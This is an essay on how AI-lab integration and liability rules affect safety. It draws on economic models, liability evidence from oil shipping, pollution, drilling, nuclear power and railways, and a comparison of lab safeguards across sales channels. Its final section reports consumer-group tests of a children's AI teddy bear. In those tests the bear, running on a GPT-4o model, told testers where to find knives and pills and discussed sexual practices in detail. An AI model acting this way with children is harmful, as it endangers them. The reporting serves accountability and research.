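Tsoy's joint optimum coordinates the safety spending of the developer and every deployer in the market, although the deployers still compete on how much to sell. Investment falls because nobody spends money on safety to win customers from anyone else. A lab that owned one of the five travel chatbots would still want to take customers from the other four, so the $0.38 doesn't apply to it and isn't evidence against integration. The lab's decisions about the underlying model are harder to predict, because a safer model would also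 help the rivals that buy it. Tsoy doesn't work out the case of an integrated lab with competitors.

More competition doesn't always lead to more safety. In this model, it makes deployers spend more than a cartel would want them to, but it also reduces each deployer's sales. The $1.41 is a gain per sale, and a deployer with four close rivals makes only about 38% as many sales as one whose product has no close substitute. Taking both effects into account, its incentive to invest is about 46% lower.

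Qian and colleagues find a similar problem in a model with one developer and two competing deployers. When prices fall, a deployer gains less from fine-tuning, so its product may get worse. Policies that encourage price competition benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while policies that encourage competition on quality always benefit them. The model is about quality in general and probably applies best to the kinds of safety that customers notice.

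### What the developer spends when it sells to many deployers

The developer's safety work benefits every deployer at once, but it receives only part of that benefit in fees. Let *s* be its share and *C* the price of a unit of its data. If the deployers also do some safety work, the developer uses

*n* = (*m* × *s* × *ρ* × *c* / *C*)^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

The deployers' data price, *c*, appears because the developer's work saves them from buying data of their own. If the developer does all of the safety work, it uses

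*n* = (*m* × *s* × *ρ* × *β* × *b* × *A* × *Q* / *C*)^(1/(1 + *ρβ*))

The smaller of the two amounts applies. If it is less than the model's starting level of 1, the developer does no extra safety work. In the joint optimum, *s* is 1 and the joint *A* replaces *A*.

Suppose the deployers sell unrelated products and have as much bargaining power as the developer. Both versions of *A* then equal 1, so the only difference is that the developer gets half the benefit of its work instead of all of it. For example, let *β* be 1, *ρ* be 0.5, both data prices be 1, and *b* × *Q* be 100. Each deployer then aims for a safety level of 10.

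With eight deployers, the developer uses 4 units of data, which gets the model to a safety level of 2, and each deployer adds the other 8 levels to reach 10. In the joint optimum, the developer would use 16 units of data and each deployer would add 6 levels, at a slightly lower total cost. The developer's underinvestment therefore wastes some money but doesn't make the products less safe, because the deployers make up the difference.

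With 40 deployers, the developer uses 100 units. That alone brings the safety level to 10, so the deployers do nothing. The joint optimum would be about 159 units and a safety level of 12.6, with about a fifth fewer accidents. In this case, the developer's underinvestment does make the products less safe, because no deployer acting alone finds it worthwhile to raise the safety level above 10.

When competition is strong, the developer can instead spend more on safety than the firms would jointly want. If the five close rivals in the earlier example pay a subscription and leave all the safety work to the developer, its incentive is half of $1.41, or about $0.71 per sale, compared with $0.38 in the joint optimum. Each deployer is willing to pay for a safer model to avoid falling behind the others, even though the others get the same model.

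The type of fee also affects how much safety data the developer uses. If the developer charges by use, as labs usually do for API access, a fee increase that earns it $1 costs one of these deployers $1.41, because the deployer loses sales to its rivals. Deployers therefore resist higher fees, and the developer's share drops from 0.5 to about 0.35. If the deployers do part of the safety work and *ρ* is 0.5, the developer uses about half as much safety data as it would with subscriptions.

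Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model, as they do in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy attributes the difference to the latter model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining between the developer and deployers. The deployer's response when the developer cuts back also helps explain it. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 no matter how safe the developer's AI already is, so the product gets worse until the rule forces the deployer to do more. In Tsoy's model, the deployer fills the gap up to its own target, so a rule below that target changes nothing.

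Both seem plausible for different kinds of safety work. A travel agency can keep training its chatbot until complaints about cancellations fall to an acceptable level. It can't fix a flaw in the base model that it doesn't know about, and Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that deployers can't easily identify such flaws. I expect free-riding by the developer to do the most damage in the case of these flaws, since nobody downstream can compensate for it.

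 Nothing in either model settles how much safety work is of each kind.

Tsoy also considers making the developer pay for some of the accidents. If the law only moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, and the firms can bargain over the deployers' safety work as well as the fee, the only change is that the developer charges more. This matches the Equivalence Principle from the previous section. Releasing the weights openly has a larger effect, because no developer collects fees from all the deployers, so nobody gets paid for safety work that benefits them all. Each deployer makes its product only as safe as it finds worthwhile.

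Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophes. Tsoy assumes that the deployers are alike and that AI gives them only a modest cost advantage.

### When nobody outside the lab can see how accurate the model is

In both of these models, deployers know how safe the developer has made its AI. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) drop this assumption in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. Their deployer is an expert, such as a physician choosing between a risky operation and an established drug.

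The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy and sets a price. The physician sees the price but not the spending, and decides whether to buy the AI. If the AI recommends the operation, the physician can pay to check whether the recommendation is a hallucination, meaning that it rests on false information. The physician then chooses a treatment. If an operation that the AI recommended harms the patient, the law makes either the physician or the developer pay.

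If the physician pays the damages, the physician checks the AI's advice whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on extra accuracy, because the physician can't see it and so won't pay more for it. If the developer pays the damages, it has a reason to make the AI more accurate, but the physician has less reason to check, because following the AI's advice shifts the damages onto the developer.

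The table compares the outcomes using the paper's illustrative figures. The operation would harm 30% of patients. The physician gains 4 from operating, but if the operation harms the patient, the patient loses 20 and the physician loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The comparison also assumes that the AI starts out reliable half of the time and that its recommendation is otherwise a coin toss. The last two rows extend the calculation to a single company that employs the physician and develops the AI.

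| Who pays for the patient's harm | AI reliable | Physician checks? | Chance of harm | Net value, counting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| One company that owns both | 64% | Yes | 1.1% | 1.33 |
| Nobody, though one company owns both | 50% | No | 30% | −3.2 |

The integrated company in the third row knows how accurate its AI is and bears the cost of mistakes, so it improves the AI and checks the results. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the physician pay for mistakes would work equally well if the AI's accuracy were publicly visible. This is close to Hay and Spier's result for products whose safety buyers can see.

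In the last row, the company always operates, whatever the AI recommends. When an operation is harmful, the company loses 4 in reputation, which cancels out the 4 it earns, and the patient bears the other 20. A separate physician who didn't have to pay would do the same, so ownership makes no difference here.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the developer pay produces more total value once the AI starts out accurate enough, which with these figures means reliable about 65% of the time. Patients may still get hurt more often, though. If the AI starts at 80%, making the developer pay raises the net value from 2.04 to 2.19, but it also raises the chance of harm from 0.6% to 1.6%. The gain in value comes from more successful operations and fewer checks.

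Developers can also free-ride on physicians' checking. A physician whose reputation is valuable enough will check the AI's output even when the developer pays for the harm. If those checks catch 80% of hallucinations, each improvement in accuracy saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would without them, so the developer invests less in accuracy. Better checking can therefore make the AI less accurate, sometimes less than is efficient.

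These results assume that both sides can pay for the harm and that they can't write a contract that depends on whether harm occurs.

### Harm that no customer pays to avoid

A single owner in these models gains from safety only when it brings in revenue or saves money. Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts profits and consumers' benefit from lower prices, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. By that measure, the best value of *A* for the five close rivals is about 1.19, so at 1.41 they spend too much on safety. An extension adds the harm that firms don't compensate. If more safety data could eventually prevent all of that harm, and the harm exceeds about 22% of what accidents cost the deployers, then the deployers spend too little on safety, and a joint owner of the whole market would spend even less.

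The same thing happens in the illustration based on Laufer and colleagues. Suppose each unit of safety also spares bystanders a harm of 1, which neither firm pays for. The best level of safety for society is then 2, but the separate firms still provide 0.5 and the single owner still provides 1, because the bystanders' losses don't affect their profits. If customers didn't pay for safety either, the single owner would provide none.

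Suppose the two separate firms each had to pay for half of the bystanders' losses. Each would then gain 1 from another unit of safety instead of 0.5, and together they would reach a safety level of 1, the same as a merged firm would reach without liability. A single owner that had to pay for all the losses would reach 2.

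## What happened in other industries?

A firm that faces liability for a harm can try to prevent it or leave the dangerous work to somebody else. In the earlier example, a wealthy lab and a small deployer together saved $4 million a year by letting the deployer run the product. Chemical makers and oil companies have had the same choice for decades, and economists have studied what they did.

Very few of these studies compare a firm that owns a hazardous activity with an otherwise identical firm that doesn't. Ownership usually changed along with something else, such as the owner's wealth or the strictness of the law, and the results often reflect the other change more than the change in ownership.

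### Leaving the hazard to a smaller firm

A worker who handles a carcinogen at 25 may fall ill at 55, long after the employer has closed. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that such delays, together with the size of the eventual damages, give firms a reason to hand dangerous stages of production to separate companies. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that US states commonly hold shareholders liable for a dissolved company's debts for only three to five years. A small contractor can therefore do the work, pay out its profits and close, and its shareholders may no longer be liable when the first worker is diagnosed.

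Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether the wish to escape liability led more small firms to enter the US economy between 1967 and 1980. The number of small firms grew faster in hazardous industries than the overall trend would predict. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) quotes their estimate that the wish to escape liability had raised the number of small corporations in the whole economy by roughly 20%.

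That is a very large effect, and the motive is inferred from where small firms appeared. The same years brought new federal rules on workplace safety and pollution, which may have affected large and small firms differently. Hansmann and Kraakman also point out that the study doesn't report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. If many were, the large firms still owned the hazardous operations and had only limited their legal liability for them.

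Barney, Edwards and Ringleb (1992), in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, studied vertical integration more directly. They found that firms facing liability for their employees' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to split production between companies, and that small firms' production in those industries grew. Ringleb worked on both studies, so they aren't entirely independent. Both studies measured how firms organized the work, not whether more workers got sick as a result.

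Liability can also discourage a large firm from helping its contractors work safely. Brooks describes research by the economist James Rebitzer on petrochemical companies, where employer liability encouraged large firms to leave the safety training and supervision of some workers to outside companies, even though the large firms were often better able to do both. In one case against Standard Oil, a court found enough evidence that the company controlled its contractors' training to hold it responsible for their negligence. Much of that evidence was that Standard Oil had given them safety manuals. These findings are about the effect of the liability rule rather than ownership, since the same company owns the plant whichever firm trains the workers.

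Investors can push firms in a similar direction. Steimer, in *ESG Investing's Blind Spot*, describes a 2026 study by Yan, Zhang and Li of companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2006 to 2019. Companies under strong pressure from environmentally minded investors had lower emissions of their own, but they sometimes shifted pollution to their suppliers, and the combined total didn't fall. The researchers used changes in share ownership that resulted from mergers and acquisitions among investors, which makes it less likely that greener companies had attracted greener investors. They measured the effect of scrutiny that covers a company but not its suppliers.

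### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon's own shipping subsidiary ran the tanker, so the most notorious US spill up to then came from an integrated company.

Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Tanker operators had previously needed to be able to pay at least $250,000 after a spill, and the Act raised that minimum to $10 million. It also let states set stricter rules. According to Brooks, all 23 coastal states did so, and 20 of them put no limit on a company's liability.

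Many people in the industry expected the large oil companies to stop shipping oil themselves and leave it to small firms with old ships and few assets. In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman cited Shell's announced plan to hire independent carriers as an example of firms reorganizing to escape liability.

Brooks found the opposite. He used shipping records from the US Army Corps of Engineers to track about 20 of the largest oil companies. From 1982 to 1989, they carried between 27% and 29% of the crude oil moved by water within the United States. Their share rose to 62% in 1990 and was about 67% from 1992 onward. The tonnage they carried more than doubled in one year, from 52 million to 110 million.

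Brooks checked several other explanations. Pipelines and railways didn't take over the independents' business. Most independent carriers stayed in the US market, and their rates had returned to pre-1990 levels by 1992, so the large companies could have gone on hiring them. In the United Kingdom, where liability law hadn't changed much, the large companies' domestic tanker shipments rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year, while their US tanker shipments rose by 114% and stayed high.

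The speed of the change is still puzzling. The act became law in August 1990, yet the figures for that whole year had already doubled. The companies may have moved early, since states had begun to tighten their laws in 1989. But their share of the US tanker fleet was 31% in both 1989 and 1991, and it reached 42% only in 1996, mainly because the independents cut back. Brooks attributes the delay to the cost of adding and removing ships, which doesn't explain how the companies doubled their cargo in the meantime. They may have leased ships and run them with their own crews, or the way the records assigned cargo to companies may have changed. Brooks's consistency checks used the same records, so they can't rule out such a change.

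Some companies also tried to distance themselves from their ships. Exxon moved its shipping into a subsidiary called SeaRiver, though it denied doing so to avoid liability, and Texaco took its name off a fleet of 31 tankers. Ashland and Marathon sold shipping businesses. Brooks's totals therefore include companies that kept shipping within the corporate group but put more legal distance between the parent company and the ships.

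Wood's *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market* offers separate support from states that make the owner of the cargo liable for a spill as well as the owner of the ship. Its data on port calls suggest that tankers belonging to major oil companies were more likely than other tankers to visit ports in those states. Because federal law is the same in every port, comparing states is a better test of the effect of liability than comparing the years before and after 1990. But the states may differ in other ways, such as which companies have refineries there.

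### Why more liability can work both ways

Brooks uses an example to explain why an oil company might keep a hazard in-house. Suppose a shipping job brings in $100,000, or nothing if there is an accident. Careful work costs $10,000 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident, while careless work costs $2,000 and leaves a 2% chance. An accident does $1 million of damage, which the oil company can pay in full but a contractor with only $500,000 cannot.

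If the oil company does the job itself, it expects to make $79,000 by being careful and $76,000 by being careless, so it is careful. The contractor doesn't have enough assets to pay full damages. Care would cost it an extra $8,000 and reduce its expected damages by only $5,000, so it is careless, and the chance of an accident doubles. The two firms together still expect to make $86,000, more than the oil company would make alone, because the victims of an accident would go without half of their compensation.

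The oil company could offer the contractor a bonus for avoiding accidents, but it would have to be about $300,000 to make being careful worthwhile for the contractor, far more than the job brings in.

In the next scenario, a court may order the oil company to pay whatever the contractor can't. The table shows the results of Brooks's formulas for three probabilities of such an order and two sizes of accident.

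| Chance that the oil company pays the contractor's unpaid damages | $1 million accident: profit in-house | $1 million accident: profit if contracted out | $2 million accident: profit in-house | $2 million accident: profit if contracted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $79,000 | $86,000 | $69,000 | $86,000 |
| 60% | $79,000 | $80,000 | $69,000 | $68,000 |
| 100% | $79,000 | $76,000 | $69,000 | $56,000 |

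If the oil company never pays for its contractor's accidents, doubling the damages makes contracting out more attractive, because the gain rises from $7,000 to $17,000. If the company has a 60% chance of paying, doubling the damages leads it to take the job back.

The findings of Ringleb and Wiggins and those of Brooks can therefore both be right. When a disease takes 30 years to appear, a victim may struggle to trace it to the contractor, let alone to the large firm that hired the contractor, so the large firm's situation is probably close to the top row. An oil spill is visible at once, and it is easy to find out whose oil it was. Florida, for example, makes the cargo's owner liable for cleanup costs that the ship's owner and operator don't pay, unless the ship meets the state's financial security rules. Chevron told Brooks that managing its own transport was the best way to limit its risk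 from a spill.

Tankers and barges spilled much less after 1990. The figures Brooks reports average 3.3 million gallons a year from 1985 to 1988 and 0.7 million from 1991 to 1995, a fall of nearly 80%. Ownership can't be credited with all of this, because the act also required double hulls on new ships, less oil was moving by water, and oil companies that still hired independents began to inspect the hired ships much more strictly. Comparing spill rates on the companies' own ships with those on hired ones would show whether ownership made shipping safer, but Brooks doesn't make that comparison.

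### Owning a plant without paying for its pollution

A parent company owns its subsidiaries but usually doesn't have to pay their debts. Researchers can therefore study what an owner does when it controls a hazard but bears only part of the cost.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies a US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), on the federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Each cleanup costs about $43 million on average. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent had controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as the site's operator only if it had run the facility directly. The decision gave parents new protection in some parts of the country but changed little where courts had already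 followed a narrow rule.

Akey and Appel compared plants in one group of regions with plants in the other that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

The plants had done less to prevent pollution, and hadn't raised their output or hired more people. Changes to production that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15% to 17%, while measures that sound cheaper, such as better record-keeping, didn't change measurably. The increase in pollution was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters most. Investors seem to have valued that protection, because shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around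 the court's hearing.

The owner was the same before and after the decision, so the study separates the effect of liability from the effect of ownership better than any other study here. It shows that an owner takes less care when it bears less of the cost. It can't show whether an independent company would have polluted more than the subsidiary did. The effect is also fairly small, perhaps because solvent subsidiaries still had to pay for their own sites.

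Under *Bestfoods*, a parent company also benefits from staying out of a plant's daily work, because it becomes liable by running the facility. Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, argue that large groups gain further protection by placing polluting plants several layers down, in subsidiaries of subsidiaries. Each layer makes it harder to prove that the parent took part in the plant's operations. Dow Chemical, for instance, had 33 US subsidiaries in five layers in 2013.

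Lee and Bansal examined about 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest US chemical groups. The most polluting sites tended to be separated from the parent company by more layers of subsidiaries. According to the Strategic Management Society's summary of the study, each additional layer was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. For groups based in states with weak environmental rules, a polluting site was about as likely to belong to the parent as to a distant subsidiary. For groups based in states with strict rules, the odds that a polluting site belonged to a subsidiary rose with each layer between that subsidiary and the parent.

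The difference between strict and lenient states is what one would expect if groups were hiding from regulators. But an old factory may also sit several layers below the parent simply because it came with an acquisition. The 39% is a correlation, and because every site in the sample belongs to one of the groups, it measures legal and organizational distance from the parent. Either way, the finding suggests that ownership alone doesn't make companies take care, since the owners had full authority over the dirtiest plants.

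### When Texas made small drillers buy cover

Texas had thousands of very small oil and gas producers in the late 1990s. The smallest fifth each took in less than about $27,000 a year. Sealing, or "plugging", an old well so it doesn't leak typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Plugging its wells could easily cost a small producer more than everything it owned, and if it went bankrupt, the state would have to pay.

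In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every oil and gas producer to have a bond, a financial guarantee that pays for environmental damage if the producer doesn't. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licenses, starting in March 2002. The state assigns the renewal months, so producers couldn't delay the requirement by choosing a later month. This let Boomhower compare producers that already had bonds with those that didn't yet.

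Many small producers left the industry. The share of all producers leaving rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. In an online appendix, Boomhower estimates that 28% of the smallest fifth left in the first year of the rule, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in each year. The small producers that stayed reduced their output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

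Producers that left the industry also abandoned about 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%. Blowouts, or uncontrolled eruptions from wells, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout records couldn't be reliably matched to individual firms, so these figures cover the whole state and don't show how much of the fall came from small producers.

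The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. Insurers set prices according to a driller's finances and safety record, so drillers with poor records paid more. Some drillers improved, and many of the worst left.

Boomhower's result is about solvency. Ownership doesn't explain it, because small and large producers alike operated their own wells. The result is the best evidence here that making firms able to pay for harm reduces it. It also shows that this can be done without integration, since small independent firms became safer, or closed, once somebody with money had agreed to pay for their damage.

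The rule didn't solve the problem for good. By April 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, which no solvent company is responsible for, and more than 159,000 inactive wells that could become orphans, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Small guarantees may be one reason. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) notes that the amounts states require are often too low to persuade companies to plug their wells.

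Large companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas, California, Colorado and Pennsylvania from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed hands in a typical year. Wells that earned little were the most likely to be sold, usually to a company smaller than the seller. Five years after a sale, a well that no longer produced was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that hadn't been sold.

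This comes closer to a test of separation, because the same kind of well ends up with a different owner. But it still mixes the effect of ownership with that of firm size, since wells that small companies had owned all along were also less likely to get plugged. Companies also don't choose at random which wells to sell. And a small buyer may have an honest reason to delay plugging an old well, if it can run the well more cheaply than the seller and so keep it going for longer. The study finds that wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production.

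### When governments broke up integrated companies

When a government forces or encourages an integrated industry to split, the firms are less likely to have separated to escape liability. Two well-studied cases are US nuclear power and British railways, and neither shows the fall in safety that critics feared.

For decades, regulated utilities owned every US power reactor, and the prices they could charge depended on their costs. When states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Critics worried that the new owners would skimp on safety to save money.

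Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure among workers. They also produced considerably more electricity, and running a reactor for more hours creates more opportunities for something to go wrong.

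Hausman thinks this happened because accidents had become more expensive for the owner. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so at market prices each day of operation earned a large profit, which the owner lost if the plant was forced to shut down. A utility whose prices followed its costs had less to lose from a shutdown. This incentive depends on a regulator willing to close an unsafe plant. Hausman also warns that the data can't measure the chance of a catastrophe, for which an owner's liability is limited, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

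The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures in this research. The effect of the sales was much smaller after they corrected several problems with the data and methods, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest reading is that selling the plants did no measurable harm.

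Even that is weak evidence about what happens when responsibility for a hazard is split between two firms. The sales separated nuclear plants from the utilities that delivered the electricity, but each plant still had one owner in charge of its safety. The sales also changed how the owner earned money, and often moved a reactor from a utility with one or two plants to a company with several, which could bring more experience. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement, if there was one.

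The breakup of British Rail is a closer match to an AI supply chain because it required several companies to work together to keep each train safe. From 1994 the government divided the national railway into about 100 organizations, with separate companies responsible for the track and the trains. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) examined almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003. Accident rates had been falling for 27 years before the breakup, so he checked whether they continued to fall at the same rate afterward.

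After Britain privatized its railways, accidents of every class fell faster than the earlier trend implied. Only the number of deaths in collisions and derailments was higher than the trend implied, because of one severe crash at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. Evans concluded that there was no evidence that privatization had made the railway less safe. His international review of rail restructuring, which included Japan, Canada and Australia, reached the same conclusion, although it found few relevant studies.

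An article in The Conversation takes the opposite view of British privatization in general. It reports that the annual death rate from large safety disasters was 322% higher from 1979 to 1997, when the government was selling many state companies, than from 1998 to 2007. This is weak evidence about the railway, because British Rail was still a single organization for most of the first period and Ladbroke Grove happened in the second. The comparison also doesn't separate privatization from other changes over nearly 30 years.

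Evans's method can't separate the effect of splitting the railway from the effects of private ownership, new safety equipment or closer attention from regulators. Safety might have improved even faster if British Rail had stayed whole. And since one crash was enough to reverse the result for deaths, a decade is too short to tell whether the split changed the risk of rare disasters. But the study does show that about 100 organizations could share responsibility for a hazardous system without an increase in ordinary accidents.

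### What carries over to AI

In oil shipping the rich company hires the poorer one, whereas an AI deployer pays the lab. But Brooks's reasoning still applies, because a lab also has to choose between running a risky product and leaving it to a smaller firm. Suppose damages for bad medical advice go up. If courts only ever hold the deployer liable, a lab has more reason to sell its model to a startup that offers the advice, rather than offer the advice itself. If courts often make the lab pay what the startup can't, the lab has more reason to run the product itself or refuse to sell to the startup.

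How often a lab pays for harm will probably depend on the kind of harm. A wrong dose of painkiller is more like an oil spill, because the child falls ill within hours and investigators can tell from the app's records which model answered. If a tutoring app slowly leaves children worse at reading, the startup may have closed and the lab may have replaced the model several times by the time anyone notices. That is closer to the workplace diseases that Ringleb and Wiggins studied, and a lab would have more to gain from leaving such a product to another company.

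AI labs could also become reluctant to give deployers detailed safety advice, as petrochemical companies were reluctant to train contractors. A lab knows its model best, but it may offer less advice if a court treats that advice as a sign that the lab controls the deployer's product.

The pollution studies are less informative about how carefully a lab would train its model. A safer model improves every product built on it, whereas new equipment at a chemical plant makes only that plant cleaner. A lab that moved its chatbot into a poorly funded subsidiary might spend less on age checks or on monitoring conversations, as the plants in Akey and Appel's study spent less on equipment. But it could still train the model just as carefully if its business customers would pay for it.

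Hausman's explanation for the safer reactors depends on someone being able to shut down a profitable plant. Few AI products face a regulator as powerful as the one that oversees US reactors. Where a shutdown is a real threat, a lab that had to withdraw a model would lose its API income as well as its subscribers, so it has a reason to prevent harm whether or not it owns the app.

Britain's railway is an encouraging precedent for separate firms, but the companies that replaced British Rail took over a system with established rules and experienced staff that had been getting safer for 27 years. A startup that builds an app on another company's model starts with few of these advantages.

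Compulsory insurance may carry over best, since it works on any firm with too little money to pay for the harm it causes, whatever the product. It would be harder to price for AI, because a new deployer has no safety record for an insurer to examine. If it worked as it did in Texas, some of the smallest deployers would close and their customers would move to larger firms' products, perhaps including the labs' own apps. In that case, AI products would become safer while the labs' share of the market grew, and anyone comparing the industry before and after could easily mistake the effect of insurance for an effect of ownership.

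## What can a lab see and fix in its own product that it cannot in a customer's?

A company that would have to pay for every injury still can't prevent one it doesn't know about, or one that only another company can fix. Owning the product might therefore matter because it lets a lab see and change more. If the mother with the feverish child asks the lab's own app, the lab can search its records for other parents who got the same wrong dose, add a warning to the screen that afternoon, and check a week later whether the errors have stopped. If she asks the parenting app, the lab may be able to find some of the errors, but only the app's maker can change the screen.

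Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) illustrates what a lab can see in its own app. The company analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% were about elections or voting. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, which is at most 25 in the sample. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or no more than five. Anthropic has since changed the default instructions on Claude.ai, its consumer app, to improve Claude's answers to people who want voting advice, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. Firms that build on the API write their own instructions, so their users don't automatically benefit from that change.

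### Safeguards in each channel

The table shows how much control a lab keeps over seven common safeguards in each sales channel.

| Safeguard | Lab's own app | API | Cloud resale | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation records | Whole conversations, linked to an account | Text of requests, subject to the contract | Mostly with the cloud company | None |
| Age checks | Lab's decision | Deployer's decision | Deployer's decision | Deployer's decision |
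| Crisis referrals | In the model's answers and on the screen | In the model's answers only | In the model's answers only | In the model's answers, unless somebody retrains it |
| Interface design | Lab's decision | Deployer's decision | Deployer's decision | Deployer's decision |
| Staged release | By group of users | By developer | By agreement with the cloud company | Only before publication |
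| Withdrawal of a model | Immediate | Possible, but may break customers' products | Needs the cloud company's help | Impossible once people have copies |
| Account bans | Individual users | Developers, and their users if the developer identifies them | Mostly through the cloud company | None |

A lab can monitor the text that customers' products send through its API. Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, quotes OpenAI saying it runs classifiers, programs that automatically flag suspicious text, to help protect minors. But the lab may not know who is asking, so it can't easily tell a five-year-old's question about matches from a camper's.

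Some contracts also limit what a lab can see or keep. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered business customers agreements not to store prompts or answers. Amazon has told customers of its cloud service Bedrock that the developers of the models it resells can't see customers' prompts, so those developers depend on Amazon to notice abuse. Hospitals and law firms want such terms to protect confidential information, and a lab that insisted on seeing everything would probably lose their business.

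A lab may not even know that a product uses its model. The Chinese toymaker Alilo, which makes products for children up to six, advertised a talking rabbit as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API traffic from the company's domain. Alilo may have bought access through another firm, or the advertisement may have been false. The children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) complained in a letter to toy companies that they aren't open enough about which models they use.

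Age rules differ sharply between labs' own chatbots and the products other companies build on their models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic requires users to be 18, according to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Yet OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models in products for young children, and its usage policies make the toymakers responsible for keeping minors safe. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found at least five toys online that were described as running on Gemini.

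PIRG also tested how carefully the labs screen new developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked whether the planned product was for minors. PIRG then used three platforms to build a chatbot that imitated a child's teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's question didn't stop the test.

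A lab can run a channel itself and still leave its safeguards off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from the company's own risk report, that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, 133 million in all. Contractors aren't ordinary users, but Anthropic couldn't blame a deployer for the lapse.

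### The FoloToy bear

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to talk to children unless the owner chose another model on a website. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and two other talking toys for PIRG and published the results in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* on November 13.

When Kumma ran on GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes added that a child should ask an adult. In short conversations, it usually gave a little information about drugs or sex and then tried to change the subject. In longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

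The researchers also ran Kumma on Mistral Large and asked it how to light a match. It gave step-by-step instructions and warned that matches are for grown-ups. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* also attributes the answers about knives and pills to Mistral's model, but PIRG's own report attributes them to GPT-4o.

OpenAI confirmed on November 14, a day after the report came out, that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker* reports that FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all of its products and announced a safety audit.

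FoloToy resumed sales on November 24, after what it called a full week of review and testing. The website where owners choose a model now listed two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Neither company answered Landymore when he asked whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access.

Three days later, the news agency AFP found Kumma on sale at its old price. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a chatbot-building platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Coze's international version has offered OpenAI's models in the past. FoloToy may also have offered several models at once, or left an old page online.

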